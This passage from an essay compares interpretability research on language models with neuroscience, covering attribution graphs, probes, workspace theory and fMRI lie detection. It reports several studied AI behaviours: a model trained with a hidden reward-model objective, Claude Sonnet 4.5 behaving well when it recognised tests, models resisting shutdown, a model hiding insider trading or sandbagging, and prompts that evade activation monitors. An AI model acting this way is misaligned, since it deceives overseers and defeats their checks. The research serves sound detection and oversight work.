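Replacing every MLP with these features gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time, when tested only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This is impressive for a model made of partly readable components, but far too inaccurate to stand in for the original.

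Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They run the original, measure how far each MLP's real output differs from the prediction, and add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The input to each feature is also now a simple sum, in which an earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t the amount

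a_s × w_{s→t}

that is, the activation of s times the strength of its connection to t. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If everything else contributes 1.2, then Texas supplies about 60% of the total. (These numbers are invented.)

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. A researcher then groups the remaining features by meaning.

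In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, with a dictionary of 30 million features. In one example, the model correctly answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital.

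The graph showed the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used both.

The graph describes the corrected replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a version of the prompt that had Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

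This explains an intermediate step, and nobody can trace how a person's neurons answer the same question. But because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens, not why it moved. It also doesn't explain why Dallas activates Texas, beyond showing that they are connected.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also found the model choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it, but in only about half of the poems they examined. An experienced user can usually get the overall picture from a graph within one or two hours, though checking it takes longer.

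A graph can also show that a model's stated reasoning is false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute unaided, and multiply it by 5. They told it that somebody had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. The researchers already suspected this, however, and checking a suspicion is easier than discovering a problem nobody has thought of.

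### Simple probes beat the dictionaries

Illuminating examples do not show that a method is better than the alternatives. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting when a user was asking the language model Gemma 2 for help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's safety training).

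The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data, and combinations of around 20 features that could fit it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a linear probe that uses all the activations.

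The autoencoder had lost relevant information, which was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on its reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Harmful intent may also be too vague a concept to correspond to a few features.

The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. Smith and colleagues corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could reveal such flaws about as well. They also reported that their autoencoder results often looked promising until compared with a strong alternative.

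The winning method was essentially the decoding that neuroscientists had used since the 2000s. Good access to the activations lets the method detect harmful requests very well, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model recognises them.

### Google DeepMind lowers its aims

In 2024, one of the Google DeepMind interpretability team's two main goals was to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave this research lower priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team would no longer aim for complete reverse engineering, but would work on specific safety problems, start with the simplest method, and judge success by measurable results.

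The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of harmful behaviour on Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of harmful behaviour rose to about 8%.

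The subtraction itself may have caused some of the bad behaviour, and the Google DeepMind team acknowledges that such side effects are hard to rule out. But if the result is right, researchers corrected a misleading safety test without knowing in detail how the model recognises tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

The team also gave technical reasons for giving up on complete reverse engineering. Dictionaries still leave large errors, and when researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts compensate. Newer models work through long chains of written reasoning and use outside tools, so an explanation of one token covers less of what they do. The team claimed only that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on practical tasks, not that ambitious work was useless.

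Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that insisting on results within ten years discourages important science. This worry is reasonable, but researchers cannot tell from curiosity alone whether an explanation is right. Under the team's proposed check, which is fairly undemanding, a researcher who claims to understand something should be able to predict the result of a new experiment.

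### Searching for a planted objective

A model with a known secret provides such a check. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained one using invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The researchers trained the language model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for talking about them. It also began to exploit other biases on the list, so it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

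Four teams tried to find the model's secret. The three that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and they combined interpretability with ordinary conversations and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the documents that described the biases.

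Lindsey and colleagues later examined how the objective worked. They found a feature for the biases of reward models and tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active in all 100 cases when they formatted the text as a conversation with an AI assistant, but in only one case without that format. In one example, the model wrote the poem it was asked for, then added a verse about having written it. Suppressing the features for reward-model biases reduced the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%.

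The chocolate habit, by contrast, depended mostly on other features, so training had apparently created a separate mechanism for it. The features for reward-model biases still had some influence, though. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but it answered "vegetables" when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features.

Like the planted circuits, the audit tested understanding against a known answer, but in a large model. However, the teams knew there was something to find. In an ordinary model, investigators don't know whether there is a hidden objective, and failing to find one means little unless the method would probably have found one that existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous objective, and a search would find such an objective half the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing would lower the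 chance only to about 5%. To get it below 1%, the search would have to find such objectives about 91% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a significant likelihood that their own method would miss a computation relevant to safety.

### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling an ordinary one. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI presented small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, which left each unit with a few connections.

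One of their tasks was to close a piece of text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one unit responds to any quotation mark. Another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the network removed, and the network failed at the task without the circuit.

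This explanation is short and complete enough to meet almost any of the five standards of understanding. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. But Gao and colleagues estimated that these inherently readable networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such models will become efficient enough to compete with leading ones.

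Neuroscientists cannot raise an animal with a more readable brain, so they have no equivalent of training a more readable network. If training such networks became more practical, premise 3 could matter less, because developers would not have to build networks that share the brain's tangled structure. For now, the readable networks are far less capable than the ones people worry about.

### A workspace like the brain's

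In July 2026, global workspace theory, a theory about brains, led to one of the broadest claims so far about how a language model is organised. According to the theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part becomes available to many systems at once. A person can report this part, hold it in mind and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version in terms of neurons.

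Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that Claude has something that works similarly. They needed a way to find what the model was ready to put into words. An older method, the "logit lens", treats the activations h in a middle layer as if they came from the last layer:

z = W_out h

where W_out is the table that normally converts the last layer's activations into scores z for each possible next token. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe several extensions of this idea. Its weakness is that middle layers may represent things in a different format.

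Gurnee and colleagues' "Jacobian lens" measures how small changes to the activations affect what the model goes on to write, averaged over many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of such effects.) MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarises the result as a set of concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

They report that the J-space has five properties of a workspace. The model can report its contents and can, when asked, bring a concept into the J-space and hold it there. The J-space contains intermediate steps of reasoning that the model does not write down. Many processes can use the same content, so once "France" is there, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. Most routine processing does not depend on the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using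 it, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost more complex abilities.

The first property is weaker evidence than the others. The lens selects concepts by their effect on what the model writes, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. The effects of removing the J-space are more informative, because its definition doesn't guarantee that the model would keep its grammar but lose multi-step reasoning.

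Anthropic invited outside comments on the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they discussed the work with one of its authors over several weeks, and that the paper changed partly in response. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it is not an independent replication. In *J-Space*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

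For comparing the two fields, it matters more that researchers used workspace theory to decide what to look for. Neuroscientists used ring attractor theory in the same way when studying the fly's heading circuit. But a model and a brain can perform similar functions through different mechanisms, and neuroscientists still dispute how well workspace theory describes brains. The paper identifies a channel that carries many of the model's intermediate results, but not the procedures that read from it and write to it.

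### Amodei's target and Nanda's doubts

In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, much like an MRI scan. The earlier date reflected his worry that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

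As of October 2026, there is still time to meet the goal, but the published evidence falls well short of it. Researchers have detected planted problems and some real ones they already suspected, but they have not shown that they can find most of a model's problems when nobody knows what those problems are. In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann judged that methods for explaining language models were still far from letting researchers understand all of the models' behaviours and capabilities.

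Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once hoped for something similar. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that by 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Nanda was responding to a common argument that only interpretability can show whether a sufficiently capable AI is deceiving us. According to this argument, such an AI could say whatever people wanted to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder.

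Nanda accepts that behaviour is an unreliable guide, but argues that people judge it more strictly than they judge interpretability. Superposition and the errors in dictionaries prevent confident conclusions even if a model is not trying to hide anything. He also doubts that any method can give high confidence about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He therefore does not expect interpretability to detect deception reliably in superhuman systems without a major breakthrough. He is less sure what would happen if many advanced AI systems did the research.

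Interpretability can still help detect deception. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an imperfect internal test misses half, using both would miss 10%, provided the two fail independently. Nanda wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards. That is a good reason to continue the work, but it means giving up Amodei's hope of a scan that people can trust by itself.

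Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing a month after Amodei, were harsher, calling the returns from more than a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the units behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those units explained less when the team slightly changed the task's format.

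Defenders can answer that these are mostly failures of particular methods, and that the field has found and corrected its own mistakes. Google DeepMind points to partial successes, such as discovering that models plan ahead and explaining why some resisted being shut down. The correction to the tests of Sonnet 4.5 came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, and "roughly nonexistent" is now too strong. But that correction worked by altering a pattern across many units, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Later results support interpretability broadly more than they support the approach the essay criticizes, which tries to build explanations from units and circuits.

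### The pace of the two fields

Neuroscience had a very long start, and it is still much larger.

| | Neuroscience | Interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | More than a century | About a decade, with serious work on language models since 2021 |
| Researchers | Tens of thousands | Hundreds |
| Money | Roughly $10 billion a year from the US National Institutes of Health alone | No reliable total, but probably a small fraction of this |
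| Object of study | The same species for decades | New leading models every few months |

Wiblin estimates that interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the practical approach that Google DeepMind favours. Counts of papers are less useful because much of the field's work appears on blogs that publication databases omit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched one large database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found only 23 publications for 2024, up from three for 2022.

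Far less work has gone into interpretability than into neuroscience. As a rough estimate, if the number of interpretability researchers rose steadily from 10 to 500 over five years, they would have done about 1,300 person-years of work. Thirty thousand neuroscientists do that much in about 16 days. Many neuroscientists study disease or the chemistry of cells rather than how circuits compute, but even if only one in ten studies circuits, those 3,000 would need less than six months.

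Interpretability has progressed remarkably fast for the effort put into it. In about four years, it went from finding a few readable units in language models to tracing chains of reasoning. Full access to the networks probably explains much of this speed. But researchers in a new field can choose the easiest questions, and they started with methods such as decoding that neuroscientists and others had already developed, so the early pace may not last.

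The models that interpretability researchers study also keep changing, a problem neuroscientists mostly don't have. Mice will have much the same brains in 20 years, so knowledge about them accumulates. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after the model's release, and by the end of that year Google DeepMind was discussing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Researchers have to train a new dictionary for each model and check whether earlier findings still apply. Some probably will, because different models learn some of the same features. But if developers keep changing what models can do, interpretability could progress rapidly and still fall further behind the leading models.

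### Which kind of understanding has improved

Researchers have improved most at control, the ability closest to the repair standard. They can suppress a planted objective, switch one state for another in a chain of reasoning, and reduce a model's tendency to behave differently in tests. They can also predict some specific things from a model's activations, such as whether it is processing a harmful request. They are much worse at predicting what a model will do in a new situation.

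Researchers have made less progress on replacement. The features substituted for an 18-layer model's MLPs reproduced its next token only half the time. A replacement that matches the model exactly on one prompt relies on error nodes that nobody understands. Researchers have found algorithms for particular behaviours, such as naming a state capital, but usually not their details. Their short explanations cover single behaviours or, for the J-space, a model's general organisation. Nobody has a short account of everything a large model does, and few researchers still expect one.

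This mixed result is weak evidence about premise 2. If language models were only access-limited, one might expect researchers with full access to have got further, but a few hundred people have worked on the problem for only a few years. If the models were intrinsically hard, one would still expect some behaviours to have simple explanations. The result does count against the strongest version of each view, because full access has not made large models easy to understand, yet researchers have explained parts of what they do despite their complexity.

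## Reading and steering brains without full understanding

Neuroscientists, like interpretability researchers, have got further with control than with explanation. Doctors can relieve tremor with electrodes, and engineers can turn brain activity into sentences, although neither group can fully explain how the brain produces movement or speech. In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021), Quintin Pope uses successes like these to reverse the usual argument. He argues that brains have proved surprisingly easy to read and steer, so people can probably build powerful artificial networks that are at least as legible.

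### The argument from crude electrodes

Pope imagines an alien giving researchers a collection of AI agents, some about as smart as a rat and some as smart as a person. The researchers have a few decades to study them with 1960s technology. Each agent is unique and always running, so nobody can copy, pause or rerun it. The researchers may insert at most ten electrodes, each much larger than the agent's circuits, and every operation could break the agent.

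In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work for an electric current through certain parts of their brains. Robert Heath reported similar effects in people in 1963, and this kind of stimulation has worked in every vertebrate tested so far. Judging by progress on artificial networks, few people would expect researchers to find where each agent registers reward, or to find it in about the same place in every agent.

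Pope concludes that brains must be fairly legible, since people have managed to read and steer them with such poor tools. Because evolution did not select for legibility, he argues, designs that are both capable and legible must be easy to find, and engineers who look for them on purpose should do better than evolution. He counts a system as interpretable if people can understand its algorithms or if, even without understanding them, they can change its internal states with useful, predictable effects. He accepts that overselling and selective publication probably account for some of the brain results.

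Researchers have made a language model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge and have partly suppressed another model's recognition of tests. Both results came after 2021, when it was reasonable to think that brains were easier to steer than artificial networks. These results support Pope's conclusion that networks can be at least as legible as brains, but they weaken his main reason for it, because ordinary networks are easier to steer than he assumed.

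One commenter thought brains were a poor guide to neural networks because they have to survive knocks and parasites, and so contain enough redundancy for a crude electrode to work. Training, the commenter argued, might compress a network like the shortest possible computer program, in which nobody can change one part without redesigning the rest. Pope answered that developers also train networks with random disturbances. He added that a defence against parasites should have made reward areas harder to trigger, and that the parts of a network have to stay readable to one another while they all learn.

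Another commenter distinguished "ersatz" interpretability, which gives clues such as "the AI is probably thinking about blueberries", from a real understanding of what a model does and why. They expected clues to remain useful as AI improves but feared that progress toward real understanding would stall. Pope regarded the two as points on one spectrum.

In the most serious warning, a commenter pointed out that researchers in the reward experiments had found something in the brain that almost matched a human concept, and that the small mismatch would be disastrous for anyone relying on it to control a superhuman AI. The same commenter also distinguished choosing a mind that shares your values from building one. If one person in ten shares your values, crude tools may be enough to pick out that person, but if none of them do, the tools will only sometimes help you change them, even if a surgeon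 can move individual neurons.

### What stimulation changes

Later work on reward supports the warning about concepts. Rats that press a lever thousands of times for a current to the brain seem to enjoy it. In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this with electrodes that made rats eat. They judged pleasure by the rats' faces, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. During stimulation the rats ate more, but their faces showed no more pleasure, and if anything more disgust. The current apparently made them want food without making them like it. Someone who had labelled the site "pleasure" could still have used it to control the rats' behaviour, but would have been wrong about what they enjoyed.

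In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes in a small structure deep in the brain, and an implanted device sends pulses through them, usually more than 100 a second. Günther Deuschl and colleagues tested this in 2006 on patients with advanced Parkinson's disease. Six months after surgery, the patients' movement scores without medication had improved by about 40%. Neuroscientists still debate how the treatment works. The pulses may silence nearby cells, excite their fibres or break up an abnormal rhythm.

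Pope also lists depression among the successes, but the evidence is mixed. A 2005 study reported lasting improvement in four of six patients whom other treatments had not helped. A later trial gave implants to 90 patients and left the current off in a third of them. After six months, 20% of the patients receiving stimulation had responded, compared with 17% of the others. About half had responded after two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group.

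Tremor often stops within seconds when the current is right, so doctors can adjust the settings until it does. Depression changes over weeks and for many reasons, so it is hard to tell whether an adjustment helped. Trial and error can replace a good deal of understanding, but only if the results appear quickly and are easy to see.

### Turning brain activity into sentences

Speech decoding has the same advantage. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech others could barely understand. They had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls the speech muscles. As he tried to talk, an artificial network estimated which speech sounds he was attempting, and language models chose the most likely words. Over about eight months, the system got 97.5% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000. A year earlier, a different team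 had reached about 76% with another patient.

The electrodes pick up commands on their way to the muscles. They don't show how the man chose his words, and the decoder works without that information. Accuracy is lower when people only imagine speaking. Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in 2025 that their system decoded up to 74% of imagined words correctly.

Card's patient wanted the decoder to work, and he could say whether the sentence on the screen was what he had meant. A lie detector has neither advantage, because the person who knows the truth may be trying to hide it and often nobody else can check.

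### Lie detection in the scanner

Lie detection is the closest thing in neuroscience to looking for deception inside an AI system. Pope had expected brain scans to be useless for this, but even the fairly pessimistic studies he found reported accuracies of about 75%. He asked readers to tell him if the results were less impressive than they looked.

Most research on detecting lies from brain activity uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough sign of neural activity. In a typical experiment, the subject picks a number from 3 to 8 and then denies having picked each number as it appears, so one denial is a lie and the rest are true. *Functional MRI-based lie detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) combined 23 such studies. Several areas, mainly in the frontal and parietal cortex, were more active during lies across the studies, but no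 area was active in all or nearly all of them. Studies that tried to tell whether an individual was lying, using many answers from each person, reported accuracies of 69% to 100%.

But the chosen number is special to the subject even if nobody lies about it. In one experiment that Farah and colleagues describe, three subjects also watched the numbers without answering, and all three still showed more activity for the number they had chosen, in some of the same areas. In another study, subjects memorised a banknote and a playing card, and seeing them later activated areas that earlier studies had linked to lying. The scanner may therefore have been detecting memory or attention.

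False alarms are another weakness. One team tested its method on 36 people and kept the 25 whose lies it detected. Some of them then took part in a mock crime, and all of them denied it. The method identified every liar, but it also flagged 67% of those telling the truth. At those rates, testing a group of 101 people with one liar would flag about 68 people, 67 of them truthful.

Accuracy fell much further when subjects were uncooperative. In the study that reported 100%, it dropped to 33% when they used a simple trick to disturb the measurement. Real liars may also rehearse, and in an early study memorised lies produced less activity than unrehearsed ones in almost every area linked to deception. Most subjects were healthy young adults who lied because an experimenter told them to. In one study of offenders with a diagnosis related to psychopathy, many did not show the usual frontal pattern.

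### Separating lies from selfishness

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) let 33 participants choose whether to lie, rather than instructing them to. Each participant saw two ways of dividing money with a stranger, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for the stranger, or the reverse. The stranger would choose between them without seeing the amounts, and the participant could send a true or a false message about which option would earn the stranger more. In a control game with the same payoffs, the message only stated which option the participant wanted the stranger to choose, so a selfish message was not a lie.

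A predictor given two averaged scans of the same person, one lying and one being honest, told them apart 78.8% of the time. It did much worse on single messages, scoring 56.6% where guessing would score 50%. It also predicted selfish choices about as well in the control game, where nobody was lying. Much of its apparent lie detection therefore came from detecting something that lying and selfishness share.

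Lee and colleagues then removed the shared part. Let b be the list of weights that the predictor gives to each small volume of the brain, and C the list of how strongly activity in each volume varies with selfishness in the control game. The corrected weights are

b′ = b − λ [(C · b) / (C · C)] C

where λ sets how much to remove. Take a brain with two volumes, b = (2, 1), C = (1, 1) and λ = 1. Then b′ = (0.5, −0.5). Selfishness raises both volumes equally, so it cancels out, and the predictor now relies on the difference between them.

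| What the predictor has to tell apart, one message at a time | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lies and honest messages | 56.6% | 56.0% |
| Selfish and generous choices in the control game | 55.4% | About chance |
| Lies and selfish choices that are not lies | About chance | 53.3% |

The correction suggests that some signal specific to deception exists. But 53.3% is far too low for a practical lie detector, and one control game removes only what it measures. Removing the effect of fear of being caught, for example, would require another control game.

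### Why courts have not relied on it

Two American companies began selling fMRI lie detection in 2006. In the best-known case, Lorne Semrau, on trial for healthcare fraud, offered scans as evidence that he had not meant to break the law. One of his three sessions had indicated deception, but the company discounted it, saying he was tired. An expert witness said the method wrongly classed truth-tellers as liars 60% to 70% of the time, according to Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases*.

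American courts generally admit scientific evidence under one of two standards. Under the first, judges consider whether experts in the field accept the method. Under the second, they also consider whether researchers have tested it, whether its error rate is known, and whether there are standards for using it. The judges in Semrau's case found that nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory and that the test differed from those in published research. The appeal court treated the question as one that no jurisdiction had decided before, and it upheld the exclusion in 2012. It also objected that the prosecution had not known about the test beforehand.

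Judges had rejected such scans every time lawyers presented them, according to Henry Greely, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Can A Brain Scan Tell If You're Lying?*. He thought that even if the scans were better than the polygraph, that was not good enough. Some jurisdictions do accept evidence from electrical recordings of the brain in limited circumstances, according to Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System* (2026).

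Someone who claims an AI is deceptive could face similar demands. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince others unless the model's behaviour also showed the deception.

### Deception probes in language models

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried the same idea on Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on its activations, using one set of examples in which they instructed the model to be honest or dishonest and another from simple role-play. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model hides insider trading from its manager or deliberately underperforms on a test.

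The best probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. This is far better than any fMRI result on single statements. The probe reads exact activations, whereas fMRI measures blood flow over several seconds in volumes that each contain a huge number of neurons.

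Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered the probe's performance too low for a robust defence. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of these, but its 1% false alarm rate would also produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

The probe could also be responding to something that usually accompanies deception, as Lee's predictor responded to selfishness. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested existing detection methods on *Liars' Bench*, a later collection of more than 70,000 true and false statements from four open models. The methods consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those a reader could not identify from the transcript alone, which are the cases where a probe would be most useful.

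Networks can also evade probes, much as people can evade brain scanners. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues optimised prompts that led a model to produce harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. Their attacks often cut a monitor's detection rate from 100% to zero. Because the researchers designed these attacks, they don't show that a model would hide its own deception.

Such faults are much easier to find in artificial networks. Researchers can repeat Lee's kind of control on exactly the same network, with hundreds of alternative explanations, in the time it takes to recruit 33 people. A commenter on Pope's essay thought people might be easier to calibrate, since a subject in a scanner can tell a few truths and a few lies. The reply was that getting a model to lie reliably is harder at first, but it can then supply far more examples.

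### Features that make brains easier to read

Pope and others have suggested that brains are easier to read partly because of how they are built. A surgeon treating Parkinson's disease knows roughly where to place the electrode before seeing the patient's brain, because the target is in about the same place in every patient. The location of a function in an artificial network can change when the network is retrained.

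A participant in another online discussion, who had studied brains for years, added that brains are slow to rewire. The participant described a neuron as rooted in San Diego with an output fibre that reaches New York. The fibre can switch to a building a few doors away, but it cannot move to Washington. On this view, a person could not hide fear from implanted electrodes by shifting it to another part of the brain. That may be right, but the scanner results show that a person can sometimes defeat the measurement without shifting anything to another part of the brain. Someone else objected that artificial networks also have fixed wiring and learn only by changing connection strengths, yet can still learn a great variety of functions.

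*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) gives a more exact reason why single neurons can be readable. A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, and firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons represent two independent quantities, x and y, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. In a separate code, each neuron represents one quantity. In a mixed code, one neuron represents (x + y)/√2 and the other represents (x − y)/√2. The two codes carry the same information, and they would use the same energy if firing rates could be negative.

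But each neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate from going negative. The separate code needs a baseline of 1, and the mixed code needs √2, because x and y can both be extreme at once. If energy is the average of the squared rates, added over both neurons, then

separate: 2 × (1/3 + 1) ≈ 2.67

mixed: 2 × (1/3 + 2) ≈ 4.67

The mixed code uses 75% more energy, so a brain that saves energy should end up with one neuron for each quantity, which is also the easiest code for a researcher to read. But if x and y are never extreme together, the mixed code can use less energy. Whittington and Dorrell use this dependence on the inputs to explain why some neurons that track an animal's position shift their activity towards rewards.

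Long fibres take up space and energy too, which favours placing neurons with similar roles close together. Whittington and Dorrell think these few constraints explain a lot about single neurons and make the brain more interpretable than people often assume. They admit their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", particularly for vision, where nobody knows the algorithm and often nobody knows the task either.

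### Building these features into artificial networks

Some of these constraints have little downside but may not help much. The activations of GPT-2's MLP units can go only slightly below zero, yet many of the units are polysemantic. The two-neuron example assumes as many neurons as quantities, but a language model seems to represent far more features than it has units.

Pope suggested training networks without dropout, a method that randomly switches off some units during training, often 10% of them. At that rate, a feature stored in one unit is lost 10% of the time, so a network has to spread it over at least three units to keep it 99.9% of the time. He cited work showing that other techniques can provide dropout's benefits. But EleutherAI trained its Pythia models without dropout, and they also contain polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features, so dropout cannot be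 the main cause of such units.

In 2023, Ziming Liu and colleagues imitated the brain's pressure to keep wiring short. They gave each unit in small networks a position in space and penalised long connections during training. On simple tasks, the networks split into visible modules. Removing most connections, as OpenAI did in its readable transformers, also makes networks easier to understand but needs far more computing.

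Dividing a network into parts does not guarantee that each part has a recognisable job. Many language models contain blocks of units called "experts" and save computation by activating only a few of these blocks for each token. When the French company Mistral examined the experts in its Mixtral model, it found no obvious division by subject. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues presented in 2024, developers choose where an ability is located by letting certain training data change only certain parts of the network. They can later remove the ability by removing those parts. This is the nearest equivalent to a brain region in a known place, but the experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, so the method's drawbacks at full scale are uncertain. Developers would also have to know in advance which abilities they want to separate.

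Neuroscientists share a psychology with their human subjects, and this is the advantage that engineers would find hardest to copy. A neuroscientist who studies fear or lying already knows roughly what these are, and can ask the subject what happened. Language models learn from human writing, which may be why researchers so often find features that match familiar concepts such as "Texas". A network trained mainly by playing games against itself, or by trial and error on problems that people cannot solve, is less likely to use concepts that researchers would recognise.

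## When the network knows more than its interpreters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. According to premise 4, a network like AlphaZero's is harder to understand than one that only matches human ability.

Brains provide little direct evidence about interpreting networks that know more than we do, since no known brain is generally more capable than a human one. But some animals outperform people at particular tasks, and neuroscientists have partly explained a few of these abilities. The moustached bat finds insects in the dark by listening for echoes of its own calls. Some blind people can judge distance from the echoes of their own tongue clicks, but they couldn't catch insects this way. In 1979, Nobuo Suga and William O'Neill reported neurons in the bat's auditory cortex that respond when an echo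 follows a call after a particular delay. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds comes from an object about 1.7 metres away. The bat's ability doesn't depend on a concept that people lack. Physicists already understood echoes, so Suga and O'Neill knew what to test.

### Three ways to outperform people

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) suggests that superhuman ability may come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge people don't have. A slightly different division helps in judging how hard a network is to interpret.

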